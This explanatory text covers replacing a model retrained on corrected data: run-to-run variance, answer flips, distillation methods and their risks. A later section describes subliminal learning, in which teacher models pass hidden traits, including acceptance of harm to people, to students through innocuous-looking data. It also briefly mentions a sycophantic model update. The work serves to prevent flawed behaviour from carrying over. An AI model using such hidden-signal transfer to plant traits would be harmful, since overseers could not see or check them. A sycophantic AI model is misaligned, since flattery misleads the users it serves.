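runs in each group ≥ 2 × (3.24 × σ/Δ)²

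The number 3.24 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 1.28, which gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ.

| Difference to detect | Runs in each group |
|---|---|
| Twice the standard deviation between runs | 6 |
| Equal to the standard deviation | 21 |
| Half the standard deviation | 84 |

In the invented example, accuracy has a standard deviation of about half a point across the controls. Detecting a one-point gain reliably would take six controls and six corrected models, and detecting a half-point gain would take 21 of each.

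A control for random variation between training runs overturned five conclusions that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already written down. They were fine-tuning Qwen3.6, a language model with 36 billion parameters, to reason in Greek, and had spent weeks improving their training data in response to small changes in test scores. When they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Sampling error, the usual allowance for chance in which questions a test contains, was ±3.4 points for their 1,000 questions, and they estimated the variation between runs at roughly twice that.

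By the formula, they would have needed about 11 runs in each group to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points. They could not do even 11. These numbers are also uncertain, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% range for the standard deviation was 2.3 to 27.7 points, so confirming the largest effect could take anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs in each group.

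In the pretraining runs by Madaan and colleagues, sampling error was the larger of the two. The difference may come partly from one bad run in the Greek experiment. The model that scored 68.7 left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, and its logic score was about 20 points lower. Other behaviour was steady, as all three models reasoned in Greek and their typical reasoning was between 132 and 152 words long. An owner should therefore measure rerun variation separately for each behaviour that matters.

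Control runs that repeat only post-training will miss much of the variation in a language model's refusals. If the law forbids further training on the bad data, the owner can train several models on the corrected data and compare them with one another. This measures how much models vary when training is repeated, but it cannot separate the correction's average effect from the peculiarities of the one old model.

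### Flip rates in published experiments

Yan and colleagues compared two publicly available ResNet-152 image classifiers that differed only in their starting parameters. Both were right on 78.3% of ImageNet photographs, but they gave different answers on 10.4%. If half of those differences were right answers becoming wrong, replacing one model with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the photographs. *ELODI* (2022) cites similar rates of 4–5% between image classifiers with identical accuracy, and notes that the new errors include some made with high confidence.

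The next table converts published results to both rates. Sheng and Lu report the second rate, and the other papers report the first.

| Change of model | Test | Accuracy | Flips, share of all cases | Flips, share of old correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained again (Yan and colleagues) | ImageNet photographs | 69.8% → 69.7% | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Image classifier, twice the training data (Yan and colleagues) | ImageNet photographs | 71.4% → 76.4% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
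| Llama 1 → Llama 2 (Echterhoff and colleagues) | Choosing a sensible ending | 72.7% → 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Phi 1.5 → Phi 2 (Echterhoff and colleagues) | Choosing a sensible ending | 69.8% → 78.0% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 → Llama 2 (Echterhoff and colleagues) | School mathematics | 24.5% → 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Llama 3 → Llama 3.1 (Sheng and Lu) | Academic multiple choice | 31.7% → 31.1% | 9.2% | 29% |

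Echterhoff and colleagues found more flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. Retraining on corrected data may therefore cause many flips, because correcting a small part of the data usually changes average accuracy very little.

These language-model figures can't be used to estimate the effect of a correction, because the new versions differed from the old ones in much more than a few bad examples and neither study trained controls. Some of the old correct answers were lucky guesses. On one science test in Sheng and Lu, the models scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and between 29% and 47% of the old correct answers were wrong after an update. On school mathematics, where Qwen2.5 was already right about nine times in ten, only 2.6% of its correct answers became wrong after the update to Qwen3.

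Starting from shared parameters doesn't prevent flips either. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier twice from the same pretrained parameters on photographs of plants and animals, and 7.8% of all answers were negative flips, meaning the first model was right and the second was wrong. They also tried adding training data and starting from the old model's parameters, but the new models still produced some negative flips.

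### Predicting which answers will break

Checking every case for flips requires the right answers, which an owner often lacks for live requests. Sheng and Lu therefore tested whether the models' own outputs reveal which answers an update will break, using five updates to language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen non-flip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

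On academic multiple-choice questions, low confidence in the new model was the best warning sign, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85. But this test covered only questions that the old model had answered correctly. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, as an owner without an answer key would have to, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence also picks out questions that both models get wrong, which aren't flips.

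For harder mathematics and computer programs, comparing the probabilities that the two models assigned to the same reply often helped predict flips. The benefit varied from update to update, and combining several signals rarely beat the best single one. The old model's low confidence predicted flips fairly well on multiple choice, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84, but the scores on one programming test were between 0.44 and 0.64, so the flips were not simply the questions that were hard for the old model.

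Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the best of three examples, this repaired 5 of 17 flips on a programming test and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, one signal for picking risky requests gave no net gain and another gave a small loss, because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so an owner should expect smaller gains. If the old model is flawed, any request sent back to it may also trigger the original fault.

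### Why distance between parameters is a poor test

Comparing the two models' parameters can mislead an owner who lacks good test cases, as the toy network with swapped neurons showed. The postal service's classifier gives another example. Suppose it adds an adjustable constant to each of its ten scores, one per digit, and the scores for an image never differ by more than 15. Adding 20 to the constant for "four" makes the classifier read every image as a four. Adding 20 to all ten constants changes the parameters ten times as much, measured by the sum of the changes, but leaves every answer and probability the same. Even if the distance between the parameters perfectly tracked the amount of change, an owner could not tell from it which answers had changed or whether they had improved.

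Comparing the models' internal activity is only a little better. Sheng and Lu measured how far the final internal vectors moved between versions on the same text. This distance predicted flips with scores of 0.56 to 0.71 on the academic multiple-choice questions, and the scores never exceeded 0.59 on school mathematics. A workflow that stores those vectors, such as the photo search described earlier, needs this comparison, but for most owners comparing the answers is a better test.

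### When to reject a replacement

The owner should decide what would count as failure before seeing the results, because it is easy to explain away a flip once the new model is ready. These are good reasons to reject it:

- It still makes the original error on new examples about as often as the controls do.
- It fails a case that the owner listed in advance as critical. Even if the controls show that chance is the likely cause, users will still meet the error.
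- It breaks clearly more correct answers than any control. The correction may have removed good data along with the bad, or something else in the training may have changed.
- Its new errors fall mainly on one group of users or one kind of input, even if average accuracy has risen.
- It complies with harmful requests that the old model reliably refused.
- A system that depends on it stops working, for example because its confidence no longer drops on unreadable input.
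- Experienced testers find its behaviour wrong in a way that no test measures. After the sycophantic update, OpenAI committed itself to blocking releases on such grounds even when the measurements look good.

If the new model is rejected and similar failures appear in some control runs but not others, another run on the same corrected data may be acceptable. If no control run shows similar failures, the owner should check the corrected data first. An owner who trains several candidates and picks the one with the fewest flips should test it again on cases that were not used to choose it, because its low flip count is usually partly due to chance.

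## Carrying wanted behaviour into the new model

The owner of a replacement model can test it for lost behaviour and also train it to keep that behaviour. The usual method is distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Engineers first used it to fit the abilities of a large model into a smaller one. It is difficult to use here because the teacher is the model the owner wants to replace.

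### Matching the old model's outputs

The training loss has two parts:

loss = label loss + λ × distance between the two models' outputs

The label loss is the ordinary training loss, computed on the corrected labels. The distance is usually either the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities or the squared difference between their scores. The weight λ sets the balance between the label loss and the distance. Setting λ to zero gives plain retraining, while a very large λ makes the new model copy the old one, including its errors.

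With the KL divergence, a network that can fit an image freely reaches the lowest loss when it gives each digit the probability

(label + λ × old probability) / (1 + λ)

where "label" is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. Suppose the postal service's old classifier gives a crossed seven a 95% probability of being a four and 5% of being a seven. With λ = 0.5, the new classifier's probability for seven is 68%. With λ = 1 it is 53%, and with λ = 2 it is 37%, so the classifier still answers "four". The fault survives whenever λ is above about 1.1, although the label is now correct.

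The same pull is useful on other images because it supplies information that the labels lack. Networks A and B both fit the four XOR examples but give different outputs at the centre of the square. If the owner adds the centre as a training input, with A's output as the target, B no longer fits. That input needs no label, so distillation can also use unlabelled data.

### Matching it most closely where it was right

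Training the new model to imitate the old one on every example also makes it less likely to correct the old model's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore proposed focal distillation, which multiplies the distance between the two models' outputs on each training example by α + β if the old model got that example right, and by α alone if it got it wrong.

They tested it by training the same image classifier, ResNet-18, twice on ImageNet and matching the scores of the first network while training the second. The share of photographs that went from right to wrong fell by almost two thirds, while the error rate rose by 0.18 percentage points:

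| α | β | What the new model matches | Negative flips | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| 0 | 1 | Only correct outputs | 5.25% | 31.52% |
| 1 | 0 | All outputs equally | 3.90% | 31.12% |
| 1 | 5 | All outputs, correct ones most | 2.35% | 30.47% |
| 1 | 20 | Almost only correct outputs | 6.94% | 33.55% |

Matching only the old model's correct outputs worked worse than matching all of them. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from every example before it can avoid flips. This is a problem for the owner of a flawed model, because α, the weight on matching every example, also transfers the flaw.

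Matching probabilities worked about as well as matching scores, but only when the researchers divided all scores by a large number, such as 100, before converting them to probabilities. Without this division, a confident classifier gives nearly all the probability to one label, so its probabilities contain little information beyond the label.

Accuracy fell more when the data changed. With twice as much training data for the new model, focal distillation reduced flips from 3.98% to 2.85% but raised the error rate from 23.65% to 24.77%.

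### Versions for language models

Xie and colleagues reached a similar loss by starting instead from the requirement that the new model make no negative flips. Training cannot enforce this directly because the number of flips changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. They replaced the count with the KL divergence and applied it only to examples that the new model was currently flipping. Averaged over seven language tasks, this reduced flips between two fine-tuning runs of BERT from 4.3% to 3.0% and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. On the largest task, however, flips rose from 3.6% to 4.3%.

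In *MUSCLE*, a method by Echterhoff and colleagues, the owner fine-tunes the new language model for a task in the usual way, then continues training a copy. For each token, the copy learns to match the fine-tuned new model if its own prediction is correct and the old model if it is wrong. The method worked best when the old and new models were about equally accurate, as an owner should expect after a small correction. When the old model was much weaker, the method had little effect or reduced accuracy.

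*FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats the language model just before preference training as the "old" model. Preference training is the stage of post-training in which a model learns to favour the better of two replies. If this training makes a reply that people preferred less probable than it was before, *FlipGuard* adds a term to the loss that raises its probability again. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the method gave the fewest replies that were worse than the old model's in all eight combinations of dataset and training method. In the best case, the share of worse replies fell from 53.6% to 28.0%, compared with 41.9% for ordinary distillation. The share of replies that the judge preferred to the old model's also fell in two of the eight combinations, once from 50.0% to 44.1%.

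For pairs of replies that people have already ranked, *FlipGuard* uses the earlier model only to determine where to correct the new one, and takes the target from the data. This makes it safer than copying the earlier model's outputs. For a crossed seven whose label has been corrected, a similar rule would raise the new classifier's probability for "seven" only if it fell below the old classifier's 5%.

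*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers that have to learn new classes, which tends to damage performance on the old ones. The student model has two teachers. It learns from the old model where that model was right, and from an independently trained new model where that one was right. During training, the method also adds a fixed bonus to the new classes' scores, which makes the student separate the old classes more widely once the bonus is removed.

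| Method | Update | Negative flips, without → with | Accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | ResNet-18, trained again | 6.4% → 2.4% | 69.7% → 69.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | BERT, fine-tuned again | 4.3% → 3.0% | 84.1% → 85.8% |
| Echterhoff and colleagues | Llama 1 → Llama 2, choosing a sensible ending | 10.3% → 6.1% | 72.9% → 79.5% |
| Echterhoff and colleagues | Phi 1.5 → Phi 2, same test | 3.1% → 3.3% | 78.0% → 77.9% |
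| Echterhoff and colleagues | Phi 1 → Phi 1.5, school mathematics | 2.0% → 2.0% | 30.0% → 27.0% |
| Ricci and colleagues | ResNet-18 with new classes, ImageNet | 9.2% → 6.1% | 67.1% → 67.2% |

Distillation therefore takes little compute and often reduces flips. But none of these experiments used an old model with a known fault that the new one had to avoid. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that their method might transfer the old model's biases, but they did not test for this.

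### Averaging several retrained models

Owners can also reduce flips without using the old model as a teacher, by training several new models and averaging their scores. *ELODI* explains why this works. A model's score for an image is the average over all possible training runs plus a chance deviation with variance σ². The difference between the scores of two single models from the same recipe has variance 2σ². Replacing each single model with an average of m models reduces this variance to 2σ²/m, so large changes in score become rarer and fewer answers flip.

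Averaging scores across many retrained models removes the variation between runs, but not any change that the correction itself makes to the average score.

Averaging helps less when the old model is a single network, as it usually is. Averaging eight new models then reduces the variance of the difference between old and new scores only from 2σ² to 1.125σ², which makes the typical difference a quarter smaller. The answers can still become much steadier. When Xie and colleagues had five new BERT models vote, flips against the old BERT fell from 4.3% to 1.9%, lower than with distillation. When the new models were a larger version of BERT, voting reduced flips only from 4.6% to 3.6%, while distillation reduced them to 2.9%.

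Yan and colleagues averaged 16 networks for the old model and 16 for the new one, which reduced flips from 6.44% to 1.70% and the error rate from 30.3% to 26.0%. But the owner has to train 16 networks and run all of them for every request.

*ELODI* avoids the need to run several networks by distilling their average into one. In an update from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, the flip rate was 4.30% with ordinary training, 1.95% with averages of eight networks, and 2.11% with single networks distilled from such averages. The distilled new network was also slightly more accurate than an ordinary one. The owner still has to train eight networks and a ninth to imitate them, and the result depends on the old network having been distilled from an average too. If the old network was trained ordinarily, the researchers suggest adding a term to the training loss that directly matches the new network's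 scores to the old one's.

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the parameters of several new models reduces flips as much as averaging their outputs does, and leaves only one model to run. This should work for models fine-tuned from shared parameters, but usually not for models trained from different random starts.

If every teacher learned only from corrected data, averaging keeps the main advantage of retraining, because nothing from the flawed model enters the new one. But it preserves only what the retrained models have in common. If the old language model refused certain requests because of chance in its pretraining, there is no reason to expect an average of new models to refuse them too.

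### How imitation can bring the flaw back

A student model trained to copy its teacher also learns the teacher's mistakes. In its original form, *MUSCLE* would be a particularly poor choice for the postal service, because whenever the new classifier misread a crossed seven, the method would pull it towards the old classifier's output, "four".

Faults can also pass through outputs that contain no visible trace of them. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

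1. Tell a language model that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining replies, without telling it anything about cats.
4. Ask the copy for its favourite animal.

The copy often answered "cat", although its training data contained only numbers.

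A tiny network with one adjustable parameter, w, shows how this can happen. Its main output is a·w·x and its spare output is b·w·x, where a and b are fixed. With a = b = 1, the teacher learns its task by raising w from 1 to 3. A student with the same starting values is trained only to match the teacher's spare output, 3x. This also raises its w to 3, so its main output becomes correct even though it saw no examples of the task. A student with b = −1 instead matches the spare output by moving w to −3, so its main output becomes −3x, the opposite of the teacher's.

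*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Cloud and colleagues with digit classifiers. The teacher learned to classify digits but had spare outputs that nobody trained. A student with the same starting parameters then learned to reproduce only the spare outputs, on images of random noise. It picked up some of the teacher's ability to classify real digits, although its training included no real digits or labels.

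Their theory shows that, under certain conditions, a small training step on a teacher's outputs moves a student that began with the same initial weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's training. Kitkana and Arora (2026) found in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that this alignment stays weak but positive throughout training in the digit experiment. One proposed defence weakened the alignment but did not stop the student from learning the digits.

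### Whether new starting parameters prevent it

If the effect required both models to start from the same parameters, an owner who retrained from a new random start could train the new model on the old model's harmless outputs without much worry. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it does require this, and several tests support the claim. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that three animal preferences did not transfer between the language models OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a student from another model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

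Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the most informative test in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, because they changed the starting parameters and the data order separately. Using small Pythia language models with 160 million parameters, they trained students on number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal. They counted the students that gave that animal a higher probability than any control student. The gains in the last column are for those students only.

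| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Typical gain in probability, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

New starting parameters made the transfer much weaker but did not eliminate it. Tests with fewer runs could easily miss a gain of one or two points, which may explain the earlier negative results. Some of the strongest transfers between different models came after long training that had begun to damage the students' language.

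This protection seems to depend on the student learning only from the teacher's finished text. When Tang and colleagues had students match the teacher's probabilities, as most of the methods above do, students that shared the teacher's pretrained model had no consistent advantage over the others. Much of the transfer probably came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. When the comparison covered only the teacher's ten or so most likely tokens, removing the names from it sharply reduced the transfer, and nearly eliminated it from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one.

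Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found that a teacher model can strongly influence a student with a different base model through realistic data. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it. Both versions answered science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They then trained a smaller student, based on Qwen2.5-7B, on one set or the other. In later tests, the student avoided the harmful option 59% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. Teachers based on a Mistral model had a weaker and less regular effect, and refusals of harmful requests showed no consistent pattern.

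The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2% of positions in the answers. Leaving those positions out of the loss reduced the gap between students from 28 to 20 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23 to 10 for Granite-4.1-8B. Neither rewriting the answers with another model nor later preference training removed the effect.

It is unclear how much subliminal learning to expect in ordinary retraining. Nief and colleagues concluded that it is a fragile product of LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added parameters, and that it disappears when all parameters can change. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. With about 26,000 number lists, a student with the smallest LoRA setting named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. But full fine-tuning also transferred the preference when given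 far more data, so it may not protect an owner who distils on a very large dataset. Penalties that keep a model near its starting parameters made the transfer stronger.

Repeating only post-training preserves far more of the old refusals because the developer keeps the base model. But it also carries the greatest risk of passing on the old model's flaws, since subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student share parameters. A checkpoint from before the bad data is a safer teacher, if it already has the behaviour the developer wants to keep.

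### Choosing which outputs to imitate

In the earlier case, the postal service corrected 240 of its 300 bad labels and missed the other 60. For simplicity, assume that the 300 images are the only crossed sevens in the data, that the classifier cannot tell them apart, and that the old classifier gives each one a 95% probability of being a "four" and a 5% probability of being a "seven".

With plain retraining, the new classifier gives crossed sevens an 80% probability of being sevens, since 240 of the 300 labels say so. Now the service adds focal distillation with the KL divergence, λ = 1, α = 1 and β = 5. For the 240 corrected images the old answer counts as wrong, so the weight on imitation is 1. For the 60 missed images the old answer agrees with the bad label and counts as right, so the weight is 6. Adding everything up gives:

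probability of seven = (240 × 1.05 + 60 × 0.30) / (240 × 2 + 60 × 7) = 270/900 = 30%

The fault has returned, and excluding the 240 known images from imitation raises the figure only to 258/660, or 39%, because the 60 missed images still have their extra weight. The service has to exclude every image that could be affected, even if no one has found an error in it.

| Images | Imitate the old classifier? | Reason |
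|---|---|---|
| Anything labelled four or seven, or that the old classifier reads as either | No, use labels only | Covers bad labels that nobody has found |
| The other eight digits | Yes, most closely where it was right | Prevents unrelated flips |
| Unlabelled torn envelopes | Yes, after staff remove any with a four or seven | Keeps the low confidence that sends them to hand-sorting |

With this rule, the figure for crossed sevens returns to 80%, but about a fifth of the digits get no protection against flips. The service could use the average of several classifiers trained on the corrected labels as a second teacher for those digits, much as Ricci and colleagues use a new model beside the old one.

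The fault can also affect the old classifier's probabilities for "four" and "seven" on images of other digits. The service can leave both probabilities out of the comparison, as Tang and colleagues did with animal names. If the old classifier gives an image of a nine 80% for "nine", 15% for "four" and 5% for "one", the new one should match 94% for "nine" and 6% for "one" among the remaining digits.

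The service should then test the distilled classifier on new crossed sevens, alongside one trained on the same data without imitation. If the distilled classifier misreads more of them, the exclusions were too narrow. For a language model, the test should include ordinary tasks as well as direct questions. Feng and colleagues found that many student models did not name the teacher's favourite animal when asked for their own, but mentioned it in everyday answers such as short stories.

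### Writing the wanted behaviour down

The owner can preserve wanted behaviour without using the old model by creating training examples of it, like the torn envelopes labelled "unreadable", and holding some back as tests. A language-model developer might write requests the model should refuse, similar ones it should answer, and a reply to each.

People can read, argue about and correct these examples, which they cannot do with a table of probabilities. The examples also remain useful for every later retraining, even if the owner has to delete the old model. Xie and colleagues used CheckList, a set of behavioural tests organised by features of language, to find out which kinds of sentence an update had damaged. Developers can use such tests to decide where to add examples.

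If the developer copies the old model's replies into the examples, training the new model on them is distillation, and Tang and Yen's results suggest that checking each reply for correctness will not make the examples safe. People should write the replies, or the developer should take them from a model that never learned from the bad data.

A written list also contains only what somebody thought to include. Few people at OpenAI would have listed the conversational warmth that users missed in GPT-4o, and no obvious label would have captured it. Labels also leave out gradual behaviour, such as how the old classifier's confidence falls as a digit becomes more smudged. Distillation can transfer both, because the old model gives an output for any input. A written list is therefore better for behaviour that must survive, such as refusals and critical cases. Selective distillation is better for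 behaviour nobody listed, provided that the owner can say which outputs the flaw may have affected.
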